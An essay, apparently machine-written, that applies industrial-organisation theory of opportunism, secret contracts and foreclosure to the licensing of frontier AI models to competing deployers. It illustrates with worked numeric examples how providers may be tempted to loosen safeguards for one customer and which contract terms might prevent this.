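# Commitment problems in licensing frontier AI models to competing deployers

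## How frontier models are licensed and what a deployer can loosen

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Few companies can afford to train one, so most firms that sell AI products build them on a model licensed from another company. The company that trains and licenses the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the *provider*. A firm or public agency that builds a product or service on the licensed model is a *deployer*. A bank with a chatbot for its customers is a deployer, and so are rival start-ups that each sell lawyers a research assistant built on the same model.

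Providers license their models with safeguards and usage restrictions. A provider's *safeguards* are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for abuse and checking who its customers are. A *usage restriction* is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses of the model. Both disadvantage a deployer, usually because its product won't do some tasks. A deployer may win business from its rivals if the provider relaxes these limits for it but not for them, and it would pay the provider to do so.

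That leaves the provider with a *commitment problem*. It would gain from binding itself in advance to keep its restrictions, but it will later want to loosen them, and others foresee this. The central question is when its promise to keep them is credible, which depends partly on who runs the model and who can see what happens on it.

### Three routes from provider to deployer

The most direct way to license a frontier model is through the provider's own application programming interface, or API. The deployer's software sends a request to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The deployer never holds the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In the May 2025 edition of its standard business contract (since superseded), OpenAI gave customers a non-exclusive right to build its models into their own applications and offer those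 to end users. The customer was responsible for what those users did. If an end user broke the terms, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend the user's account, suspend it directly if the customer was slow to act, or cut off the customer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a user, slow the user's access, suspend it or end it, and its filters may block an output in real time.

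When a cloud company resells a model, this control is split between the cloud company and the model's provider. Many large firms buy their AI models from the company that rents them computing, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. When a deployer uses an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft hosts the model itself and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. Microsoft also monitors for abuse. Its software looks for signs of misuse, AI models review a sample of the suspicious traffic, and Microsoft employees read some of it where necessary. The provider's training still shapes what the model will do, but the provider can't watch a particular deployer use it. Anthropic (2024) accepted a similar arrangement in its terms for customers who bought its Claude models through Google's cloud. Those customers had to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer its reasonable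 requests for information. Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but none of the content, and it is hard to enforce a ban on weapons design with only that kind of data.

The provider's remaining control on this route is mostly contractual. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who come through clouds and resellers, and to their end users. In its terms for particular models, Microsoft names xAI, Meta and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs as third-party beneficiaries, so they can enforce certain terms against an Azure customer even though the customer's contract is with Microsoft. The Black Forest Labs terms are the most demanding and require a deployer to filter or review outputs for unlawful content, monitor for abuse, and cut off any end user whom the company reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. The French provider Mistral also has restrictions in Microsoft's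 terms, but no comparable right to enforce them.

DataRobot sells a platform for building AI applications and holds its users to each model maker's terms as though they had bought directly from the maker (DataRobot, 2026). For Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, it lists Amazon's policies as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic's rules therefore reach the firm using the model through both Amazon and DataRobot.

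With downloadable weights, the deployer runs the model on its own machines. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024, describes how little control the provider then has. A deployer can *fine-tune* the model (train it further on new data) and so remove the original safeguards. Monitoring may be infeasible, and the provider cannot recall a system that others have built on the weights. The provider can publish a licence that forbids harmful uses, but normally only the rights holder or its agent can enforce it, through legal action or public pressure. The paper adds that people can also misuse closed models through prompts and sometimes through fine-tuning, but that the providers of those models have more direct means of noticing and responding.

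A provider that releases weights has therefore made its main decision about technical safeguards once, for everybody. The temptation to relax safeguards one deal at a time arises when providers offer models through an API or a cloud platform. Some models are available both ways. Deployers can download Meta's Llama models or use them on Azure, so one that dislikes Microsoft's filters can download the weights and run the model without those filters.

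### What a deployer can loosen

A *strict licence* keeps the provider's standard safeguards and restrictions, and a *loose licence* relaxes some of them. The provider can relax at least five things, each without changing the others.

Changing a written restriction takes no engineering. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid weapons development, real-money gambling and national security work without the company's approval, among other things. Other rules allow a use but make it more expensive. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before a firm uses it to reject a loan application or rank job candidates. A lender excused from that rule would save the reviewers' wages while its competitors still had to pay for review.

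Filters are separate programs that check prompts and outputs and block some of them. On Azure, Microsoft lets every customer adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts. Turning a filter partly or fully off requires approval, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover API customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers lose that cover if they disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant filtering or safety features, so deployers can evidently control some of those features.

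Trained refusals are harder to adjust for one customer because they are part of the model's weights. To change them, the provider has to supply a differently trained version or let the deployer fine-tune one. Azure offers fine-tuning, and Microsoft tests the resulting model for harmful responses but logs only whether it is fit to deploy.

In monitoring, a person or program reviews past use for patterns. When Microsoft approves an Azure customer for modified monitoring, it stops storing the customer's prompts for human review, though automated review may continue. Microsoft tells these customers to confirm the change by checking that a setting in their own account reads "false", but it describes no way for a rival to confirm it.

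Finally, a provider can vet the end users of a deployer's product or take the deployer's word for who they are. OpenAI has moved back and forth on how much it checks in advance. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications in October 2022, and two weeks later it replaced the registration of applications with monitoring. The version of the policies effective from November 2026 requires OpenAI's review and approval in some cases, including national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and platforms that give third parties direct access to the models.

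A provider can loosen one of these five without loosening the others. A filter may still block requests from a security firm that has written permission to study malicious code, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A prohibition can also remain in force when the filter is off. Loosening can be justified. Providers run verification programmes for customers with a legitimate need, and OpenAI argues that some otherwise prohibited uses benefit society with the right safeguards. A promise never to make exceptions would be easier to check than a promise to make only justified ones, but probably worse for the world.

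### Exception, breach and non-enforcement

If a deployer's product starts doing something the provider's published policy forbids, a rival who notices can't tell which of three things has happened.

The provider may have changed the contract by granting an exception, in which case the deployer is still keeping to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both openly reserve this option. OpenAI considers exceptions case by case, based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by selected government bodies. The company weighs factors including the agency's legal authority and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces.

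Or the deployer may have broken the terms, for example by telling the provider that it was building a study aid and then selling a ghostwriting service for exams. In that case the provider has been deceived, and it needs better detection and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

The remaining possibility is that the deployer broke the terms and the provider did not enforce them. Providers make their enforcement powers optional. The May 2025 contract allowed OpenAI to suspend a customer for a violation but did not require it to, and a waiver clause let it overlook one default without giving up its right to act on the next. A large customer might get more patience than a small one without anyone signing an exception.

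The commitment problem concerns the exceptions a provider grants and the breaches it overlooks, since both are its own choices. Undetected breaches can also result from the provider's choices, because it will discover fewer if it cuts back its monitoring. When models are resold through a cloud platform, exceptions may come from the reseller instead. For example, when an Azure customer gets permission to turn off a filter on an OpenAI model, the permission comes from Microsoft, so a promise by OpenAI about its own conduct would not cover it unless OpenAI also bound Microsoft.

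The cases are even harder to tell apart because the deals are private. Under the May 2025 contract, the order form that OpenAI and a customer signed overrode the usage policies wherever the two conflicted. Neither side could make public statements about the agreement without the other's written permission. The public could read the general rules but not the order form that might have changed them for a particular customer.

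### To whom a provider can promise

A provider could promise each deployer, in its contract, to hold competing deployers to the same rules. The standard terms offer little of this kind. OpenAI's May 2025 contract excluded all third-party rights, so a deployer could not sue over a breach of a rival's agreement. Microsoft's terms for xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs do include third-party rights, but these let the provider act against the deployer.

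The provider could also make a promise to the public, which is roughly what a published usage policy does. Anyone can read the policy, but few readers could sue the provider over it, and the provider can rewrite it. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries from February 2021 to October 2026. Under the May 2025 contract, OpenAI could change its policies by posting the new version, with at least thirty days' notice if it judged that the change materially affected the customer. Changes generally did not apply to order forms that a customer had already signed, so two competitors could run the same model under different versions of the rules without either having asked for special treatment.

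A published policy that reserves exceptions also binds the developer less than it appears to. Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor restrictions for a government customer if it judges the contract's restrictions and the safeguards adequate. Such an exception wouldn't violate the policy, so an outsider who wanted to object would have to dispute Anthropic's judgment, probably without seeing the contract.

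A promise to a regulator is different again, because a regulator may have legal powers to demand records and impose penalties.

### A promise worth making that nobody believes

An ordinary franchise shows why the promise is hard to make credible. Suppose a burger chain has two restaurants in one town, with different owners, and requires both to close at ten. If both do, each franchise is worth 100,000 a year to its owner before the fee to the chain. If only the first restaurant may stay open late, it draws customers from the second, and the franchises are worth 130,000 and 50,000. If both stay open late, they split a thin night trade and pay for extra staff, and each is worth 70,000. (The numbers are invented.)

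The chain does best when both close at ten, since it can then charge up to 200,000 in total fees. But suppose the second owner has already agreed to pay 100,000. The chain can now quietly sell the first owner permission to stay open late, for a fee of up to 130,000. Together the chain and the first owner gain 30,000, while the second owner loses 50,000. Economists call such a side deal *opportunism*.

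The second owner can foresee this before signing and won't pay 100,000 for a franchise that may be worth half that. The first owner has a similar worry about paying 130,000, because the chain could sell the same permission across town the next day. If both expect late opening everywhere, neither will pay more than 70,000, and the chain collects 140,000 at most. A believable promise to enforce the closing time would have earned the chain another 60,000 a year, but it can't collect that money because nothing stops it from making the second deal.

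A provider that licenses a model to two rival deployers may promise each that it will not loosen the safeguards for the other. Even if the provider intends to keep that promise, the deployers may doubt that it will turn down the next good offer for looser terms. The people whom a loose licence puts at risk may have no part in either contract.

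## Why a supplier undercuts its own restrictions in secret deals

A patent owner can have the same problem as the burger chain, because each new licence lowers the value of those already sold. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) uses this example to introduce a theory of suppliers that have no competitors but still can't earn a monopolist's profit.

The theory began as a reply to Chicago School antitrust scholars, who held that a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit. A monopoly supplier could therefore collect the whole profit through its prices and would gain nothing by buying one of its customers or shutting others out. Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) argued that this holds only if the supplier makes its offers in public or can enforce an exclusive deal. Otherwise it will sell more than the amount that maximises the combined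 profit of the supplier and its buyers. O'Brien and Shaffer (1992) reached a similar result for retailers that compete by setting prices. McAfee and Schwartz's *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (1994) described how each buyer fears that the supplier will renegotiate a rival's contract at that buyer's expense.

### One supplier and two competing buyers

Rey and Tirole reduce the problem to one supplier and two buyers, A and B. The buyers turn each unit they purchase into one unit of an identical final good. The supplier makes each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a quantity for a total price, and the buyers then sell what they have at whatever price clears the market. Since the supplier knows the market and the buyers can't haggle, it can charge each buyer everything the buyer expects to earn.

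Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Say the final good sells for 24 minus the number of units on the market, and production costs nothing. If the buyers sell 12 units between them, the price is 12 and they take in 144, which is the most this market can yield. (At 11 or 13 units they would take in 143.)

When both buyers can see both offers, the supplier can collect the full 144. It offers each buyer 6 units for 72. Each sees that its rival is getting 6 as well, expects a price of 12, and accepts.

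Now suppose the offers are secret and B has agreed to take 6 units for 72. The supplier and A can choose the quantity that is best for the two of them, given B's 6 units. If A takes *q* units, the price is 18 − *q* and A's revenue is *q*(18 − *q*), which is highest at 9 units. The price drops to 9 and A takes in 81 instead of 72, so A and the supplier have 9 more to share. B paid 72 for its 6 units but sells them for 54. B can work this out before it signs, so it will turn the offer down.

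Selling everything to one buyer doesn't help. Hart and Tirole point out that a buyer that paid the whole monopoly profit for the monopoly quantity would know that the supplier could still make money by serving its rival. If A paid 144 for 12 units, the supplier could then sell B another 6 for up to 36. The price would fall to 6, and A would get back only half of what it paid.

The temptation ends only when neither buyer can agree on a better deal with the supplier, given what the other buyer has. Here that happens at 8 units each. If B has 8, A's revenue from *q* units is *q*(16 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 8. The price is then 8, and total revenue is 128 instead of 144. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, and two independent producers would choose the same quantities if each took the other's output as given.

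Let *P*(*Q*) be the price when *Q* units are on the market and *c* the cost of making one. The supplier would like to choose the quantity per buyer, *q*, that maximises [*P*(2*q*) − *c*] × 2*q*. In secret deals it instead chooses each buyer's quantity *x* to maximise [*P*(*x* + *q*) − *c*] × *x*, where *q* is the rival's quantity. The second expression leaves out how much an extra unit lowers the value of the rival's purchase. The supplier ignores that loss because it has already collected the rival's payment, or expects to, and a secret deal won't change that payment.

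With two buyers the supplier loses only 16 of its 144, but the loss grows quickly with the number of buyers. In the same market it would earn 108 from three buyers, 80 from five and 44 from eleven. Rey and Tirole show that the supplier's profit tends to zero as the number of identical buyers increases, and they expect the problem to be worse when the buyers' products are closer substitutes. They compare the problem to one that Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist that sells a durable good gains by cutting its price once the keenest customers have bought, so those customers expect the cut and wait.

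Hart and Tirole doubt that A could enforce a contract limiting what the supplier sells to B. If the supplier is serving B anyway, A would have to prove that a shipment contained 200 units and not 100. They add in a footnote that enforcement is even harder when the promise concerns the quality of service, and safeguards are closer to quality than to quantity. A deployer can't see its rival's filters or, on Azure, look up the rival's monitoring setting. Publishing the offer doesn't solve the problem, because the parties can always add a hidden side contract, which is why Hart and Tirole assume secrecy. OpenAI's confidential order forms could override its published usage policies in much the same way.

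### What a buyer concludes from an unexpected offer

Suppose that A expected 6 units and the supplier offers it 9. A can't see B's offer, so it has to guess.

Under *passive beliefs*, A assumes that B was still offered the 6 units everyone expected. A therefore forecasts a price of 9 and will pay up to 81. The supplier gains 9 by departing from the plan, so the joint-profit outcome breaks down as described above.

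Under *symmetric beliefs*, A assumes that B has received the same unexpected offer. It expects 18 units on the market and a price of 6, so it will pay at most 54, less than the 72 the supplier could get by selling it 6 units. A buyer with these beliefs will pay at most *q*(24 − 2*q*) for any quantity *q*, which is highest when *q* is 6. The supplier therefore keeps its promise and earns 144, even though neither buyer can see the other's contract.

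So whether the theory predicts that the supplier will keep its promise depends on how buyers interpret an unexpected offer. Rey and Tirole call the symmetric assumption "not very appealing". In their model, the supplier produces to order, and its income from B depends only on B's contract. When it offers A better terms, it has no new reason to change B's, so A has no reason to think that it did. The supplier treats A and B as separate markets, even though A and B know that they compete.

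McAfee and Schwartz (1995), in *The non-existence of pairwise-proof equilibrium*, give a different justification for passive beliefs. A buyer might treat a surprising offer as a mistake by the supplier. If a separate employee deals with each buyer, a mistake with one buyer is no evidence of a mistake with another. They find this justification less convincing when one person handles all the deals, or when the supplier's profit from one buyer depends on its terms with another.

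Passive beliefs also make less sense when the supplier knows something that the buyers don't. Rey and Tirole mention a supplier with private information about its costs. A buyer that gets a generous offer may infer that costs have fallen, in which case its rival has probably had a generous offer too. They note that this may make it easier for a supplier with opaque costs to commit. Similarly, an AI deployer that unexpectedly gets permission to switch off a filter may conclude that the provider now worries less about misuse or badly needs revenue. The deployer would then have little reason to assume that the provider was still holding competitors to the old rules.

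In their 1994 paper, McAfee and Schwartz introduced *wary beliefs*. A buyer with wary beliefs assumes that the supplier has offered its rival whatever deal is most profitable for the supplier, given the buyer's own offer, and that the rival reasons in the same way. Rey and Vergé (2003), in *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts*, show that wary and passive beliefs are the same when buyers choose quantities and never see each other's contracts. The supplier's best offer to one buyer then doesn't depend on the other's contract, so a wary buyer makes the same guess about its rival's offer as a passive buyer would.

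The guesses diverge when retailers set prices and order stock as their customers buy. If A cuts its price, B sells less and orders less, so the supplier's income from B now depends on A's contract. Rey and Vergé find that with passive beliefs this market may have no stable outcome. The only candidate is for the supplier to sell each unit at cost and make its money from fixed fees. But if the supplier raises the unit price to both retailers at once, each thinks that it alone is paying more. Each raises its retail price and loses some customers to the other, and the supplier earns a margin on the units those customers buy. When the two products are close enough substitutes, the supplier gains from changing both contracts even though it would not gain from changing only one. With a simple linear demand, this happens once an extra unit from a rival lowers a retailer's price by more than half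 as much as an extra unit of its own.

Wary beliefs give a stable outcome in the linear version of that market. The retail price is below the monopoly price but higher than under passive beliefs, in cases where passive beliefs also give a stable outcome. Rey and Vergé conclude that the opportunism problem doesn't depend on one particular assumption about beliefs, though its size does. Access to a model through an API is probably closer to this case than to a shipment of fixed size, since the deployer calls the model as its customers use it. If so, opportunism in deals with AI deployers should be milder than in the simplest economic model, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

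O'Brien and Shaffer left beliefs out and looked for a "contract equilibrium", a set of contracts in which the supplier and any one buyer could not do better by changing their own contract while all the others stayed the same. Rey and Vergé regard this as more ad hoc, because a supplier can also change several deals at once. McAfee and Schwartz found that if there are four or more buyers, and they learn each other's terms after signing but before competing, then under fairly ordinary conditions only contracts that lose the supplier money would survive every two-party renegotiation. They concluded that economists should use contract equilibrium with care, even though it gives an intuitive answer when the contracts stay secret. Laboratory experiments can help show which beliefs buyers hold.

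### A worked example with safeguards

The original models are about quantities, but the same reasoning applies to any contract term that helps one buyer at another's expense. The numbers in the next example are again invented.

Two deployers, A and B, build competing products on one provider's model. If both have strict licences, each earns 60 a year before paying the provider. A deployer with a loose licence takes 25 from a rival with a strict one. A loose licence also leads to more misuse, which makes customers wary of anything built on that model and costs each deployer 12, or 24 in total.

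If only A has a loose licence, A earns 60 + 25 − 12 = 73 and B earns 60 − 25 − 12 = 23. If both have loose licences, neither takes business from the other, but each loses 12 twice and earns 60 − 24 = 36.

| Licences | A earns | B earns | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| A loose, B strict | 73 | 23 | 96 |
| Both loose | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Suppose both deployers expect strict licences and are ready to pay 60 each. The provider now secretly offers A a loose one. Under passive beliefs, A still thinks B's licence is strict, so it will pay up to 73, 13 more than before. The provider can do the same with B. It would then collect 146 from two firms that earn 72 between them, so it could not expect this to work again.

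Deployers that understand the provider's position won't pay 60 for a strict licence. They will expect both licences to be loose, because loosening one gains the provider and that customer 13 between them, whichever licence the other deployer has. A loose licence raises a deployer's earnings from 60 to 73 if its rival's licence is strict, and from 23 to 36 if its rival's is loose. A deployer that expects its rival to have a loose licence will therefore pay at most 36 for a loose licence. Joint profit falls from 120 to 72, and so does the most that the provider can charge the two deployers in total.

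The provider also cannot recover by secretly offering strict licences again, because a deployer that believes its rival's licence is loose will pay only 23 for a strict one.

These payoffs have the form of a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. But a deployer here can't defect alone, because the provider has to agree to each loosening. The provider also loses most from the outcome, since its fees come out of the joint profit. Each time it agrees, it and one deployer gain 13 while the other deployer loses 37.

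Public contracts restore the provider's revenue of 120. If each deployer sees both licences before it accepts, the provider can charge 60 + 60 for two strict licences, 73 + 23 for one of each, or 36 + 36 for two loose ones, so it will sell two strict licences. Symmetric beliefs have the same effect without disclosure. A deployer offered a loose licence assumes that its rival has one too and will pay only 36, so the provider earns more by selling strict licences at 60 each.

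Wary beliefs don't make the provider's promise credible in this example. Suppose A gets an unexpected offer of a loose licence and wonders what the provider has done with B. If A thought that B still had a strict licence and would trust the provider as A did, A would have to conclude that the provider could get another 13 by loosening B's licence too. A wary deployer therefore can't keep believing that its rival's licence is strict, and everyone's beliefs are consistent only if both licences are loose.

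Whether public contracts prevent this undercutting also depends on whether anyone reopens them. Do and Miklós-Thal (2020), in *Opportunism in Vertical Contracting*, object that the results of secret-offer models vary radically with the assumptions about buyers' beliefs, and they build a model that needs no such assumptions. In their model, the supplier renegotiates with each buyer at random times, never with both at once. The supplier behaves opportunistically even when contracts are public, because the other buyer's fee stays fixed until that buyer's own turn to renegotiate.

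In the licensing example, suppose B has agreed to pay 60 a year and the provider openly gives A a loose licence for 73. Until B's contract is up for renewal, the provider collects 133 a year instead of 120. After that, B will pay only 23, and the provider collects 96. If the renewal is a month away, the provider gains about 1 and then loses 24 a year for as long as A keeps the loose licence. If the renewal is five years away, the provider gains 65 before those losses begin, which makes the deal much more attractive.

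Do and Miklós-Thal find the same pattern in their model. Opportunism is weaker when the firms are patient, when they renegotiate often, and when the supplier renegotiates faster with one buyer than with the other. If it renegotiates equally fast with both, some opportunism remains even when the firms are extremely patient. Short licences might therefore make a provider's promise more believable, even though they seem like a weaker commitment.

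### What changes the size of the temptation

So far the provider has cared only about fees. A loose licence may also harm the provider directly, through legal risk, extra work for its abuse team, or the departure of employees who joined because of its safety policy. If each loose licence causes the provider a loss of *u*, the provider and the deployer together gain 13 − *u* from a secret loosening. If *u* is 15, they lose 2, so the provider will keep its promise even without a contract.

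If the cost *u* is slightly too small to stop the provider from loosening its restrictions, the provider ends up worse off than one that doesn't care about misuse. With *u* at 10, each loosening still gains 3, so both licences end up loose. The provider then collects 72 and bears a cost of 20, which leaves it with 52, while a provider that didn't care would keep the full 72. Deployers also can't observe *u*, and a provider whose *u* is low has an incentive to claim that it is high.

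The provider would still be tempted if it kept only part of the gain, rather than all of it as assumed here. A large deployer might bargain for half of the 13, which would reduce the temptation, but the provider would still be 6.5 better off than if it had refused.

The number of deployers matters more. Let *s* be the business that a loose licence takes from rivals with strict licences, *h* the shared loss it causes, and *n* the number of deployers, who bear that loss equally. The deployer with the loose licence gains *s* and bears *h*/*n*, so it and the provider together gain *s* − *h*/*n*. The joint profit of the provider and all deployers falls by the full *h* whatever *n* is, because *s* only moves between deployers.

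Take *s* = 10 and *h* = 24. With two deployers the gain is 10 − 12 = −2, and the provider will keep its promise. With three it is 10 − 8 = 2, and the provider will break it. The gain turns positive because the third deployer bears part of the loss that used to fall on the two parties to the deal. The model, the safeguards and the provider's intentions are the same in both cases. With twelve deployers, the one that asks for looser terms bears a twelfth of the damage, and the gain is 10 − 2 = 8.

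This agrees with Rey and Tirole's finding that more buyers make the problem worse. Closer substitutes also make it worse, because *s* is larger when customers can easily switch between two products. The comparison holds *s* and *h* constant as *n* grows, but in real markets they may change. *s* can also be negative if customers prefer the safer product. A deployer would then lose business by loosening its restrictions and might ask the provider for stricter terms.

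### Other suppliers, and people outside the contracts

The models above have a monopoly supplier, whereas deployers of frontier AI models can choose among several providers. Rey and Tirole, following Hart and Tirole, add a second supplier with higher costs. If the second supplier's units cost 4 each in the market where the price is 24 minus the quantity, a buyer that expects its rival to sell 8 units could buy 6 from the second supplier and make a profit of 36. The first supplier must leave each buyer at least that much, so it earns 56 from the two buyers instead of 128. It still sells 8 units to each, so competition from the weaker supplier shifts profit to the buyers without restraining the first supplier's secret deals.

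A rival provider with an equally good model does more damage to the promise. If A can get loose terms from the rival, B loses its customers to A whether or not the first provider keeps its promise, and the first provider loses A's fee as well. Even a binding promise by one provider would not preserve the 120. Rey and Tirole note that public offers may also fail in such a market, because a competing supplier that isn't too inefficient can offer one buyer enough to upset the arrangement. This problem comes from competition between providers, so a provider could face it even if everyone believed its promises.

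The effect of secrecy also depends on the form of payment. The supplier in these models charges fixed amounts, or a fixed fee on top of a unit price. *Vertical relations, opportunism, and welfare* (Gaudin, 2019) studies contracts with only a unit price, which is roughly how a provider sells API access when it charges by use. Under these contracts, secrecy makes market distortions worse than public contracts would only if the retailers' choices are strategic complements, meaning for example that when one raises its price, the other wants to raise its own. This result holds for both passive and wary beliefs. The simple model's prediction about prices therefore should not be applied to every API contract.

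A more basic limit is that joint profit is a poor measure of what is good for the public. In the supply models, the supplier can't keep its promise to restrict output, and the public is better off when it breaks that promise. In the market with two buyers, the price is 12 if the supplier can commit and 8 if it can't. Consumers gain 56 from the lower price (measured by what they would have been willing to pay), while the firms lose only 16. Rey and Tirole therefore warn that a law that helps the supplier keep its promise can harm the consumers it was meant to protect.

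Loosening safeguards can harm or benefit the public. Suppose that in the licensing example each loose licence also does 30 of harm to people who buy from neither deployer, such as the targets of a fraud. Two loose licences then leave society with 72 − 60 = 12, against 120 with strict ones. Suppose instead that loosening harms no outsiders and each loose licence gives end users 30 of benefit that they don't pay for, because the old filters had been blocking legitimate medical questions. Society then has 72 + 60 = 132, so it is better off when the provider breaks its promise. The provider and the deployers earn the same amounts in both cases and will behave the same way, so their profits don't show whether the restriction was worth keeping.

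Loosening can also raise joint profit. Suppose a loose licence brings a deployer 20 of new business without taking any from its rival or damaging the model's reputation, but causes 50 of harm to outsiders. With two loose licences, the deployers earn 80 each, and the provider can charge 160 in total instead of 120. The provider will loosen both licences openly. This cheats neither deployer and involves no commitment problem, but outsiders suffer 100 of harm. Disclosing the contracts to the deployers would not protect outsiders, and neither would making the provider's promises binding, because the provider would have no reason to promise strict licences.

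## Contract terms proposed to make restrictions hold

In the licensing example, two strict licences earn 120 a year and two loose ones earn 72. Each time the provider secretly loosens a licence, it and the favoured deployer gain 13 between them, and the other deployer loses 37. Economists have studied several contract terms and forms of ownership that might keep a supplier from making such deals. Some remove the joint gain, and others make the supplier bear part of the other deployer's loss.

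### Nondiscrimination clauses

A *nondiscrimination clause* requires a supplier that gives one buyer better terms to offer them to its other buyers. The FTC, the US antitrust and consumer-protection agency, lists "most-favored-customer clause" and "most favored nations clause" as other names for it.

Suppose both deployers hold strict licences at 60 and A asks for a loose one. The provider must then offer B a loose licence too. B accepts, because once A has loose terms, B earns 36 on loose terms and only 23 on strict ones. A also earns 36, down from 60. A therefore has no reason to ask, and the provider keeps its 120.

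McAfee and Schwartz nevertheless concluded that these clauses generally can't curb opportunism, even when the buyers are identical. They studied a clause that lets a buyer swap its whole contract for a rival's. As Rey and Vergé summarise the argument, the supplier can offer a lower unit price with a higher fixed fee, a package that will attract only a few buyers.

This problem is absent from the licensing example only because a loose licence is worth 13 to the second deployer, the same as to the first. If two loose licences left each deployer with 30 instead of 36, the second would be worth only 7. The provider could then offer loose terms to everybody for an extra 10 a year. If A took the offer, it would come out 3 ahead. A loose licence would then be worth 7 to B but cost 10, so B would stay on strict terms and lose 37. The provider would have complied with the clause and still collected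 its side payment.

DeGraba (1996), in *Most‐Favored‐Customer Clauses and Multilateral Contracting*, answered that the clause should apply to each term of the contract separately. B could then claim A's looser safeguards and keep paying its old fee of 60. A would fall to 30 and the deal would collapse. DeGraba showed that this version solves the supplier's commitment problem if the seller's and the buyers' profits always move in one direction as any single term changes. Two-part tariffs (a fixed fee plus a unit price), block discounts and royalties on sales meet this condition. Rey and Vergé cite a case from his article in which resellers of telephone time complained to the US communications regulator after AT&T sold them time at one rate and then offered a lower rate to a competitor that committed to a larger block. A clause that applied to each term separately would have given the resellers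 the lower rate without the larger commitment.

It's less clear that anyone would want a competing deployer, B, to be able to claim each term of another customer's contract separately when the terms concern safeguards. A provider might turn off a filter for a security firm on condition that the firm vets its users and keeps records. If B can claim each term separately, it gets the filter turned off and skips the vetting. The provider would have to refuse the security firm or write the clause so that B must accept the conditions along with the benefit. The second option is sensible, but it brings back the loophole that McAfee and Schwartz found, because the provider can pick conditions that only its favoured customer will meet. Rey and Tirole make a similar point about prices, that a discount formally open to all customers can be designed for a few of them.

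B also has to know A's terms before it can claim them. The clause in B's contract doesn't help much if A's order form is confidential, unless B can have an auditor inspect the other contracts or the provider faces a large penalty for hiding one.

The clause has another weakness when one customer is too important to refuse. If A can force the provider to loosen its licence, the provider must offer B the same terms, and joint profit falls to 72, compared with 96 without the clause. B is better off by 13, but if each loose licence does 30 of harm to outsiders, as in one of the earlier variants, total harm rises from 30 to 60 because the clause extends an exception that might have stayed with A. But the provider also loses more by giving in, so it has a stronger reason to resist and a credible excuse for doing so. The balance depends on how likely it is that some customer will be powerful enough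 to get its way regardless. A provider that expects this could exempt that customer from the clause, though its other deployers would then have to trust it not to widen the exemption.

### Exclusive licences

The provider could also license only one deployer. Suppose that if B has no licence, 40 of its 60 in earnings moves to A and the other 20 disappears, because some of B's users want something only B makes. A then earns 100 on strict terms. A loose licence would no longer win A any customers from B, and misuse would still cost it at least the 12 it did before, so A has no reason to ask for looser terms. The provider can charge A 100.

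This is worse than the 120 from a believable promise to two deployers, but better than the 72 from two that don't believe it. Exclusivity beats the 72 if only slightly more than 12 of B's 60 moves to A. Losing users matters more when the deployers' products differ a lot. Chen and Riordan (2003), in *Vertical Integration, Exclusive Dealing, and Ex Post Cartelization*, point out that excluding a firm can't maximise joint profit if some customers prefer its product or if it can serve them more cheaply. Their model is based on the market for ready-mixed concrete, where the nearer plant has the lower delivery cost and neither plant is nearest to every building site.

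The provider might lose fewer users by granting exclusivity within a field, with one deployer for legal research and another for medical records. The two would not compete, so secretly loosening one deployer's restrictions would gain nothing and would still cost that deployer 12. But users in each field would then have only one seller, at least among products built on this model.

Even under an exclusive licence, the provider will be tempted to sell B a licence once A has paid, just as the supplier in the quantity model was tempted to serve the second buyer. But this breach is easier to detect than a change in a filter, because A has to show only that B is using the model. McAfee and Schwartz describe exclusivity as a crude form of commitment, and suggest that it may be so common because suppliers need to reassure buyers. With AI models, even showing that B is using the model can be hard,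 since B might get access through a cloud reseller and not disclose which model it uses, so the exclusive licence would have to bind resellers too.

Exclusivity also works less well when other providers exist. If B builds on a rival provider's model, A again has competitors whose customers it could take, so a loose licence regains some of its value.

### A provider that owns one of the deployers

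With *vertical integration*, the supplier owns one of the firms that compete downstream. Moellers, Normann and Snyder explain that this addresses the commitment problem because the supplier shares profits with its own unit, so it no longer wants to make deals that harm that unit.

Suppose the provider buys B. It then won't loosen A's licence, even in secret, because it could charge A only 13 more while its own unit would earn 37 less. But it still has a reason to loosen the safeguards on its own product, since its unit would earn 73 instead of 60 and the loss of 37 would fall on A. It can do this without a counterparty, so there is no contract for anyone to find.

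A can foresee this, so it will pay at most 23 for a strict licence, since it expects to compete with a looser product. The provider then makes 73 from its own unit and 23 from A, or 96 in total. If it refuses A a licence and 40 of A's 60 in earnings moves to its own unit, it makes 100, so it prefers to refuse. It would refuse whenever more than 36 of the 60 would move with A's users. Below that, it keeps A as a customer on worse terms than its own unit has. Once A is refused, the unit has no rival on the same model to take customers from, and the provider keeps the unit's safeguards strict.

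This is a version of the foreclosure result of Hart and Tirole, who examined when shutting rivals out of a market is a consequence of a merger and when it is the purpose. In the earlier market, where the price is 24 minus the quantity, a supplier that owns A can sell 12 units through A and none to B, earning the full profit of 144 that it couldn't get through secret deals with two independent buyers. It loses no customers by excluding B because the two firms' goods are identical.

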